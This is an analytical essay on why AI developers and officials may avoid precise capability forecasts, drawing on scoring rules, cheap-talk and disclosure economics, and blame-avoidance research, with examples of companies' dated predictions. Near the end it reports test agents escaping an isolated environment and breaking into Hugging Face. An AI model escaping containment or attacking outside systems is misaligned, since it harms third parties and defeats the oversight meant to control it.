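# Why decision-makers may not want precise AI timelines and capability forecasts

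## What makes a capability forecast precise, and who has to act on it

A capability forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a specified task, or how likely they are to become able to do it. The task might be running a research project unsupervised or guiding an amateur through making a weapon. A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a given level of capability. AI companies, government analysts, academics and forecasting firms all produce these forecasts. They matter because protective measures take time to put in place. A company cannot secure its computers against a foreign intelligence service in a week, and a legislature rarely passes a law in a month.

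Capability forecasts vary greatly in precision, meaning how narrowly they specify an event, a date and a probability. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The date range spanned only months, but the event was defined much more loosely, as systems whose intellect would match or exceed that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and the word "expect" did not specify a probability. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, first had to work out which observable events would count as "powerful AI".

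### Four things a forecast can leave open

A forecaster can leave unspecified the event, the date, the probability, or what anyone will do if the forecast comes true. The last is strictly part of the decision rather than the prediction, but it is included here because nobody is obliged to act on a forecast that has no planned response attached.

Take the warning "AI may soon pose serious cyber risks." No outcome could ever show it to be wrong. Here is one way to tighten it, with figures invented for the purpose:

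1. Fix the event. "An AI model that anyone can download will be able to break into a company's computer network without human help." The vague "risks" have become an act that somebody can watch.
2. Fix the date. "It will be able to do so by 31 December 2027." With "soon", the forecaster could have waited for ever.
3. Fix the probability. "The chance of this is 60%."
4. Write resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether the event has happened. "A national AI testing institute must report that the model took control of a test network of at least 50 machines in five out of ten attempts, with no human instructions after the start. If no institute has reported such a result by the date, the answer is no."
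5. Attach a consequence. "If an institute reports such a result, the government will give hospitals and power companies seven days, instead of thirty, to repair critical software flaws."

An outsider with no special knowledge could now settle the forecast by reading the institute's report.

The word "may" makes a forecast vaguer than it seems. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. They also describe two standard defences forecasters use when their predictions appear to have failed, which are that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Forecasters can't use the second defence if they gave a fixed date.

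Many timelines give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks several people's medians for a "Superhuman Coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Three of the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of those three moved them earlier again at the start of 2026. Readers can see these changes of mind because the forecasters all kept the same definition of the event.

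Making a forecast more precise can exclude important harms. The tightened cyber forecast, for example, leaves out AI-written scam emails and human hackers who use AI for part of the work, so a model could fail the institute's test and still do great harm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this kind of problem a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to settle rigorously, and the answers may then come too late to use. They recommend a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another.

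### Precision, accuracy and calibration

A precise forecast can still be wrong. A forecaster may say "There is a 95% chance of this by 30 June 2027" without good grounds for it. The forecast "AI will matter more to security in the coming decades" is very probably right, but it is too vague to help anyone draw up a budget.

A single outcome seldom shows whether a probability was a good one, since a forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten not to happen. Probabilities are tested by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, which takes a series of forecasts to measure. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through a set of 64. Three of the 16 events given a 25% chance happened (19%), as did nine of the 20 given 50% (45%) and nine of the 12 given 75% (exactly 75%). That is close to good calibration, except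 at the ends of the scale, where two of the eight events given no chance happened.

The Brier score turns such a record into one number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
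Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Someone who answers 50% both times scores 0.25. Someone who is certain and wrong both times scores 1.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by misstating their real opinions. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that anyone who tries to beat the system with false confidence "is fooling nobody but himself". False confidence doesn't help because the score squares the forecast errors. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by announcing rain as a certainty.

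Calibration alone does not earn a good score, either. Brier gives ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts gave higher chances of rain on the wet occasions than on the dry ones, and scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added the squared gap for "no rain" to the gap for "rain".)

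A forecast that says only that something "may" happen can't be scored this way, because it gives no number. Scoring also requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2013, which a team led by Tetlock and Mellers won, used more than 200 questions on topics such as oil prices and changes of leadership. Dangerous AI capabilities provide far fewer cases, and some will arrive only once. A minister or chief executive who asks about a forecaster's record on exactly this kind of event will usually get little evidence.

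### From forecaster to decision-maker to public

A forecaster estimates when AI will have a certain capability, and an adviser or manager takes the forecast to someone with the power to spend money, forbid something or wait. Voters, shareholders, donors and journalists later judge that person's decision, knowing how things turned out, which the decision-maker did not. They may find that the decision-maker paid for protection against a danger that never came, or ignored one that did. They can compare the decision with the forecast if it gave a date and a number, but if it was vague, the forecaster and the decision-maker can both dispute what the warning meant.

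Companies use timelines to decide how many security staff to hire, which safeguards to build first, and whether to train or release the next model. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes how a company that expects a dangerous capability in N years can work backwards to the staff it needs, so that by then users cannot talk the model out of its restrictions and thieves cannot easily copy it. If nobody there will estimate N, the company cannot plan this way. Safeguards sometimes fall behind anyway. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

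Governments have to decide whether to legislate, when their regulators will need staff who can test AI models, and how soon hospitals and power grids need better defences. In a proposal discussed by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, a group of researchers calls for governments to draw up a blueprint in advance that matches conditions, such as a specific model capability, to candidate policy responses. The timeline also affects how fast funders spend. A foundation that expects dangerous systems within two years has little reason to pay for a research programme that will produce its first results in ten. An investor has to judge whether a new data centre will earn back its cost before something better replaces it.

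An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. The developer may also promise to delay the model's release or further development until they are. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. These commitments specify the capability and the required response, but not when the capability will appear or how likely it is to appear. Karnofsky considers this a strength because people who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment. However, the people who have to prepare the safeguards still need to know by what date to have them ready.

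An AI company can make a capability forecast, decide how to act on it and also rule on whether the forecast event has occurred. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines how Anthropic judged whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the jobs of entry-level researchers. According to the review, the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Outsiders who want to score a forecast about such an event have to wait for the company's announcement and then interpret it.

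### A forecast that official wording makes hard to settle

A forecast can give a precise date and probability for an event that is hard to define. For example, FutureSearch puts a 78% probability on Anthropic making a formal public "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before 21 May 2027. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's numbered scale of safeguards, on which level 4 would come next. The question resolves YES only if Anthropic formally states that a model crosses one of three next-tier thresholds (for chemical and biological weapons, for cyberattacks, or for automated AI research) or activates equivalent next-tier safeguards.

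Anthropic no longer defines a level 4. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the levels only for safeguards on existing models, because the company found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". That is why the question includes the word "equivalent", and why somebody has to judge equivalence. An older question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025), asked in July 2025 when Anthropic would report two numbered levels of research automation. Two forecasters took part, and the page gives 14 August 2027 and 22 February 2028. Anthropic has since replaced the two levels with a single threshold in different words, so the forecast gives exact dates for something that is not in the current policy.

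On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. Under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. The doubling need not come from any one model.

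FutureSearch concludes that the filing does not settle its question, because a YES requires a statement about "a model". That reading is fair, but so is the opposite one, since the question lists automated AI research among its thresholds and Anthropic has formally and publicly said that it met that threshold. The policy does not resolve this, because Anthropic uses the threshold in two senses. It defines the threshold partly by the pace of progress, but elsewhere it calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable" and promises outside review of heavily redacted risk reports that cover such models.

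FutureSearch thinks new safeguards are the more likely route to a YES, but Anthropic could introduce them and call them policy updates or progress towards goals on its roadmap. It could also rename the tiers or publish its next risk report late. FutureSearch lists this ambiguity among the main risks to its forecast. Some of the missing 22 percentage points therefore reflect uncertainty about how Anthropic will word its documents rather than about what AI will be able to do.

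Putting a number in the official definition does not solve the problem either. Anthropic defines a doubling as two ordinary years of progress in one year. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

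This problem has already come up in a prediction market. When Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, the creator of the question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* was ready to settle it as YES. Another user then pointed out that Anthropic had written in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model definitively required those protections, and the creator decided to hold off.

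Wording like this may simply be loose because nobody yet knows how to measure what it describes. But it is also convenient for a company, which keeps some say over when it has crossed a loosely defined threshold. In the November filing, Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It does have forecasts of how future models will perform. METR lists them among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers.

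Imprecision is justified when the evidence supports nothing narrower, or when publishing a narrower forecast would do harm. It is strategic vagueness when speakers know enough to be more precise but hold back because precision would hurt their own interests. Speakers usually defend imprecision by saying that numbers would only add arbitrary detail, but Friedman, Baker and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the level of everyday phrases made them less accurate. A listener who hears only "AI may soon pose serious cyber risks" cannot tell whether the speaker's vagueness is justified or strategic.

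## Why a self-interested speaker stays vague: the economic models

Suppose an AI company has privately estimated how dangerous its next model will be. A regulator has to decide how tightly to control the model, and the company wants slightly lighter controls than the regulator does. Economists and political scientists have given several reasons why the company might answer the regulator vaguely. The company may know that nobody would believe an exact figure. It may be holding back bad news, or it may have deliberately avoided finding out. The regulator may also prefer a vague answer, because ignoring an exact one would be harder to excuse.

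### Cheap talk: when nobody would believe an exact figure

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such messages can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. In their model, the speaker divides the scale of possible truths into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The listener learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) published a corrigendum that repaired errors in one of the paper's proofs but confirmed the theorem.

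Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, works through a case with three messages in which a bank regulator talks to banks. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company talking to its regulator. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows the true level. The regulator wants a level of intervention equal to the danger, and the company wants 0.05 less. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the intervention it wants and the one it gets.

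Exact reports fail under these conditions. If the danger is 0.60, the company wants an intervention of 0.55, so it would report 0.55 to a regulator who took reports at face value. The regulator knows this and would add 0.05 back. The company would then report 0.50, the regulator would add 0.10, and so on without end.

Three broad messages do work:

| Message | Danger it covers | Regulator's intervention |
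|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Medium | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

A regulator who hears "medium" knows only the range the danger falls in, so the best response is to set intervention at the midpoint. When the danger is 0.60, the company still wants intervention of 0.55. Reporting "medium" leads to 0.15 too much intervention, but reporting "low" would lead to 0.283 too little, so the company reports truthfully. It would prefer to understate the danger slightly, but the three available messages allow only large misstatements.

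For this to hold at every level of danger, each cut-off must fall exactly where the company is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. (The figures here are rounded.)

- At danger 0.533 the company wants 0.483. "Low" gives 0.217 too little and "medium" gives 0.217 too much.
- At danger 0.867 the company wants 0.817. "Medium" gives 0.117 too little and "high" gives 0.117 too much.

Each range is 0.2 shorter than the one below it, which is four times the gap between what the two sides want. At a cut-off, the company must find the messages on either side equally attractive. Because it leans towards the lower message, that message has to be further from the true danger. A fourth message is impossible because four ranges that shrink by 0.2 each time add up to 1 only if their lengths are 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and a length can't be negative. If the two sides were only 0.01 apart,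 up to seven messages would be possible. At 0.10 there could be at most two, and at 0.25 or more the company could tell the regulator nothing useful.

The "low" message covers more than half the scale, so a regulator who hears it cannot tell a harmless model from one with a danger of 0.5. If danger grows from one model to the next, the reports are least precise early on, while there is still time to prepare. If a company instead wants investors to overestimate its models' capability, the message with the widest range is the one at the top, so "extremely capable" tells investors very little.

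The vagueness also hurts the company. Its average loss with three messages is about 0.018, but would be 0.0025 if the regulator always knew the exact danger. So before it knows its results, the company would benefit from being forced to report them exactly. A promise to do so wouldn't be enough, because once the company has the results it will want to distort them.

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied the theory to the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. The Fed has private information about its future policies, and it would like to manipulate public expectations because it would gain from announcing a different policy from the one it will later want to carry out. It therefore can't state its goals both precisely and credibly, but it can credibly give a range. Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, instead explain deliberate imprecision by a central bank's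 uncertainty about its own forecasts and its reputation, meaning how uncertain the public thinks it is. They compared their model with internal Fed documents and newspaper text and found that it largely fitted, although the Fed responded less to its reputation than the model implied. Since both models can explain vague statements from the Fed, such statements are weak evidence for Stein's explanation.

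Haubrich calls cheap talk an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for vagueness. It works only if the listener reacts abruptly. Suppose the company departs from the three messages and reports "between 0.5 and 0.8". If the regulator responds by intervening slightly less than for "medium", the company again benefits from small lies and the arrangement collapses. Haubrich adds that a large and varied audience makes this more likely, because the different reactions average out into a smooth response. AI companies speak to regulators, investors, customers and rivals at once. The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the truth exactly, which no AI company does about its future models.

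If cheap talk explains vague AI forecasts, companies should be more precise where they and the government want the same response, such as protecting models from foreign spies, than where they disagree, such as on licensing. A precise date alone doesn't refute the theory. Anthropic's dates for powerful AI, for example, conveyed no more than "within a few years" if White House officials would have reacted to both in the same way. Stronger counter-evidence would be that officials adjusted their plans to small changes in a company's unverifiable forecasts, even though the company wanted a different policy from theirs, and that they were right to trust the forecasts.

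### Silence about facts that a company could prove

A company can sometimes prove what it reports, for instance by publishing an independent laboratory's test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom on speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Such speakers should find it hard to stay silent.

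Suppose a laboratory has scored the danger of five companies' models at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each company can publish its score or say nothing. If all five say nothing, customers assume that each model has the average score, 50. The companies with 10 and 30 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies then rises to 70, so the company with 50 publishes too. The average rises again to 80, so the company with 70 publishes. Only the company with 90 is still silent, and everyone can infer that its score is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

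The argument fails if customers can't tell whether a silent company has any results. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye is usually credited with this point. Add five companies that have never tested their models, whose average danger is also 50. If the companies with 70 and 90 keep quiet, the silent group has seven members:

(5 × 50 + 70 + 90) ÷ 7 = 58.6

The company with 50 still publishes, but the one with 70 now does better by staying silent, and the one with 90 does much better, because customers treat both as if they had scored about 59. This hurts the five untested companies, because customers think their models are more dangerous than they are. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) also include uninformed firms in their model, and they write that firms that hide what they know "ride on the coattails" of firms that really do not know.

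This reasoning fits test results better than forecasts, because a company can prove that its staff wrote down a date but not that the date is right. Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are bad. A forecast that a model will soon do the work of a research team may alarm regulators and please shareholders, so a company might hide it from regulators while hinting at it to shareholders.

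Where the theory applies, it predicts that companies will publish reassuring results in detail, be vague about alarming ones, and find it harder to stay silent once outsiders know the results exist. METR has disclosed that Anthropic's redacted performance forecasts exist, so nobody can attribute the company's silence about them to ignorance. But Anthropic's stated reason for the silence is that rivals could use the information. If outsiders believe this reason, it protects the company in the same way as uncertainty about whether it had any forecasts would, whether or not the forecasts are alarming.

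If companies regularly published alarming, verified results that they could have withheld, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Anthropic's November announcement about its research-automation threshold is a poor test because it appeared in a stock-market filing, where companies have legal duties to disclose and the readers are investors, who may welcome fast progress.

### Choosing not to find out

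Polinsky and Shavell show that a law requiring companies to publish what they know can discourage them from learning more. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish good news and hide bad news. Compulsory disclosure removes that option, so the firm has less reason to test.

The ten companies in the example above show the size of the incentive. Suppose that a company cares only about how dangerous customers think its model is, and that it would be equally likely to get any of the five scores. With voluntary disclosure, a company that tests can expect customers to put its danger at 41.4 on average:

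(10 + 30 + 50 + 58.6 + 58.6) ÷ 5 = 41.4

If the firm doesn't test, customers put the danger at 58.6, so testing is worth about 17 points. With compulsory disclosure, customers put the danger at 50 on average whether or not the firm tests, so testing is worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value when disclosure is compulsory because the firm can adjust its price to the result. But if demand is linear, the firm gains only half as much from the information as society does.

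Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the bad news firms have, but firms collect more information when disclosure is voluntary, even though they publish only the good part. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Their argument for voluntary disclosure would no longer hold if the government could fully control what firms test, but in practice it controls only some testing. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one.

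The result changes if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Customers then no longer need to worry about the risk, and the two disclosure rules work equally well. If customers can also protect themselves, these firms want to publish bad news so that customers take precautions. But the model assumes full compensation, and an AI disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth.

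A speaker may also decline to learn things because nobody would believe the answer. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the speaker chooses what to learn, at a cost, before speaking. This speaker passes on everything learned, and the report is still coarse only because the speaker chose not to learn details they could not credibly pass on. Self-interest therefore explains the missing detail, even though the speaker conceals nothing.

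People sometimes avoid information even when it is free. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, participants chose between two payments to themselves and a stranger. A coin flip had decided which of two versions applied:

| Choice | Chooser gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

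Choosers could click a button, for free, to find out which version they were in. In a comparison group where everyone knew they were in version 1, 74% gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get five. When choosers had to click to find out, only 37% of those in version 1 gave up the dollar. Across both versions, 44% never clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

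Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether participants had stayed ignorant simply because they didn't bother to click. They gave 54 students paper folders instead of a computer, so that finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant, and kept the experimenters from knowing who chose what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of the choosers opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The sample was small, but later work supports the finding. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the resulting fall in altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points, less than half the fall in the original experiment.

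Some of this ignorance isn't deliberate. Grossman and Hua point to inattention as one cause, and they report studies that found no effect, including some in Norway. They also describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when the information was shown by default. But people readily look for information that would not oblige them to give anything up, which suggests that many of those who stay ignorant are avoiding an obligation. Researchers still disagree about the psychology. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, separate three possible causes: fear of looking bad, a belief that the usual norms apply less, and the wish to avoid guilt. The difference matters for AI policy. A minister who fears looking bad might ask for a forecast if refusing would make news, but publicity might not sway one who wants to avoid guilt, because people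 can feel guilty without being observed.

A student with six dollars is in a very different position from a minister or a chief executive. A minister has advisers who bring forecasts unasked, and a company needs some forecasts to plan products and buy computers. Chosen ignorance is therefore most plausible for forecasts that have no commercial use and would create a duty to act, such as the date by which a model could help an amateur make a weapon. If chosen ignorance is common, a law that requires companies to publish their danger forecasts should lead them to make fewer, or to stop writing them down. It would be evidence against chosen ignorance if a company kept making as many forecasts in the same detail after such a law, or if a government commissioned dated forecasts as readily after promising to act on them as it did before.

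### Blame, and the value of keeping options open

In the models so far, the listener always wants to know more. A minister may not, because a clear warning makes a later failure harder to explain. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters respond more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward choices off the agenda, find scapegoats, shift responsibility to others or join the popular side. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame before anything has gone wrong and avoiding it afterwards. A minister who discourages forecasts with specific dates would be avoiding blame in advance.

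Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will gain a dangerous capability within a year and do serious harm unless the government prepares. A minister's standing rises by 3 points if precautions prove timely and falls by 2 if they prove unnecessary. It falls by 10 if harm follows an ignored warning that gave a date, but by only 4 if the warning was vague.

- Dated forecast, take precautions: 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.0
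- Dated forecast, wait: 0.2 × (−10) = −2.0
- Vague forecast, wait: 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8

A minister who gets the dated forecast will take precautions, but would rather get the vague forecast and do nothing. This preference depends on how readily voters accept "nobody told us when" as an excuse. If they are less forgiving, and the penalty for a surprise is 6 instead of 4, doing nothing after a vague forecast scores −1.2 and the minister is better off with the dated forecast.

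Voters may punish excuses more than politicians expect. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. The finding is about behaviour after a crisis begins, so it doesn't show that voters would reward a politician for seeking an uncomfortable forecast beforehand. And politicians who misjudge voters will keep avoiding blame even when doing so doesn't help them.

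Fear of blame can also make politicians want more precision. Weaver found that it leads them to give up discretion, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, published by Brookings, describes how politicians pass difficult bargains to unelected bodies, often temporary commissions. A minister might accept an exact AI threshold if a regulator or a formula then decided what to do, because the minister could blame the rule. Since the theory can explain both vagueness and precision, it is testable only if it specifies who makes the decision. It then predicts that ministers who keep the decision will prefer vague forecasts, and that those who have handed it over will mind precise ones less. If ministers who kept the decision often asked publicly for dated forecasts, Weaver's account would explain little about AI.

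A minister may have a better reason to avoid commitment, because waiting can save money. Suppose a safeguard costs 10, there is an even chance that the country will need it, and the minister will know in a year. If the minister waits, the cost is nothing if the safeguard isn't needed, and 10 plus the damage done in the meantime if it is. With damage of 3, the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × (10 + 3) = 6.5, so waiting is cheaper than buying now. With damage of 12, it is 0.5 × (10 + 12) = 11, so the minister should buy now.

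This is an argument against promising a response too early, not against getting the forecast. A good forecast would help the minister judge how much damage a year's delay might do, so someone who only wants to keep options open should welcome precise forecasts in private while resisting a public promise to act on them. A minister who refuses even a confidential forecast with no obligations attached must have some other motive.

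Internal records would help distinguish these explanations. A company that expects disbelief, or is hiding bad news, will have more exact figures in its files than in its public statements. If it is hiding bad news, the exact figures it does publish will mostly be reassuring. A company that has avoided finding out will have no exact figures, so its files will look much like those of a company that tried to forecast and could not. To tell those two apart, an investigator would have to find out whether anyone at the company proposed a forecast and who rejected it.

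## What AI companies gain and lose by naming dates and dangers

The disclosure models suggest that companies might hide bad news, which would make them precise about their progress and vague about its dangers. Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI released detailed figures on how AI speeds up its own research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about the growing dangers of that acceleration. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

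### OpenAI's dated goals and undated dangers

In autumn 2025, OpenAI said it expected to have AI that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026, and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, called this a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached the first goal on time and was making "strong progress" towards the second.

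Both goals define the date more precisely than what OpenAI must achieve by then. OpenAI describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The description includes no success rate, and OpenAI itself judged whether its systems met it. The March 2028 researcher is meant to work "under human supervision", but OpenAI does not say how much supervision, or how likely the company is to meet the date.

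OpenAI is much more exact about what its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction, can do now. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main results of a follow-up that OpenAI published in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

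OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The figures are not a forecast either. If the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising by 23 points every seven months, it would pass 100% by March 2028, so a forecaster would have to decide where the curve will flatten, and the figures don't show where.

OpenAI is less precise about danger. In the September report, it admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It gave no date for when it expected to know and no probability that safety work would fall behind. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as "a brief period" in which defenders against cyberattacks may have an advantage, but "brief" could mean months or years.

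In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met it. OpenAI dates its preliminary evidence to 7 August, so outsiders had less than four weeks' notice about Astra.

However, OpenAI has published some uncomfortable facts. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it later placed extra restrictions on Astra, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI reported the 85% figure, which a company that only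 wanted to look safe would have left out.

An automated AI researcher would also be a step towards self-improving AI, which OpenAI does not yet know how to make safe. OpenAI presents March 2028 as a goal, but it is also a target date for a potentially dangerous capability.

### What other companies have dated

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a clear exception to the pattern. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he warned of "a substantial risk" that within two to three years, AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack, allowing many more people to carry one out. In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic had not determined that the model required those protections.

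In a safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers were "highly uncertain" about timelines but found it "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Google went further in a public safety summary, the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattack capability, and Google thought it possible that revised versions would reach the full threshold "in the next few months". This forecast puts a date on a specific danger, but the word "possible" makes its accuracy hard to score.

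Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and others would probably have AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In a public letter six months later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise "novel safety concerns", but he didn't say when to expect either. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". A month earlier, Musk had put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, but gave no date.

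These statements only partly fit the pattern. The companies often date capabilities, including dangerous ones, but rarely give both a date and a probability for the harm that might follow. One innocent explanation is that a company can plan its own research, while the harm also depends on attackers, defenders and governments. But this doesn't explain why a company would be vague about whether its next model will cross a threshold that the company itself defines and tests. OpenAI could have put a percentage on "may meet", as weather forecasters do with rain.

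A warning can also help the person giving it. When Amodei testified, he was asking Congress to act, and a danger two or three years away is a better reason to legislate than one that will come "eventually". Companies may therefore be most precise about dangers when they want governments to respond.

### How a warning becomes evidence

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. To show the urgency, he also quotes current and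 former OpenAI employees who see a risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The complaint includes both warnings even though neither gives a date. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly when it would happen. A more precise forecast would still have helped California, because it would have shown when OpenAI thought it needed to be ready.

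A written probability can matter even more in a negligence case, where a victim argues that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that better isolation for a test environment costs $10 million and that an escape would do $500 million of damage. The precaution is then worth its cost if the chance of an escape is above 2%:

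- Internal forecast of 10%: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million, so the company should have paid.
- Internal forecast of 0.5%: 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million, so the company could reasonably have declined.

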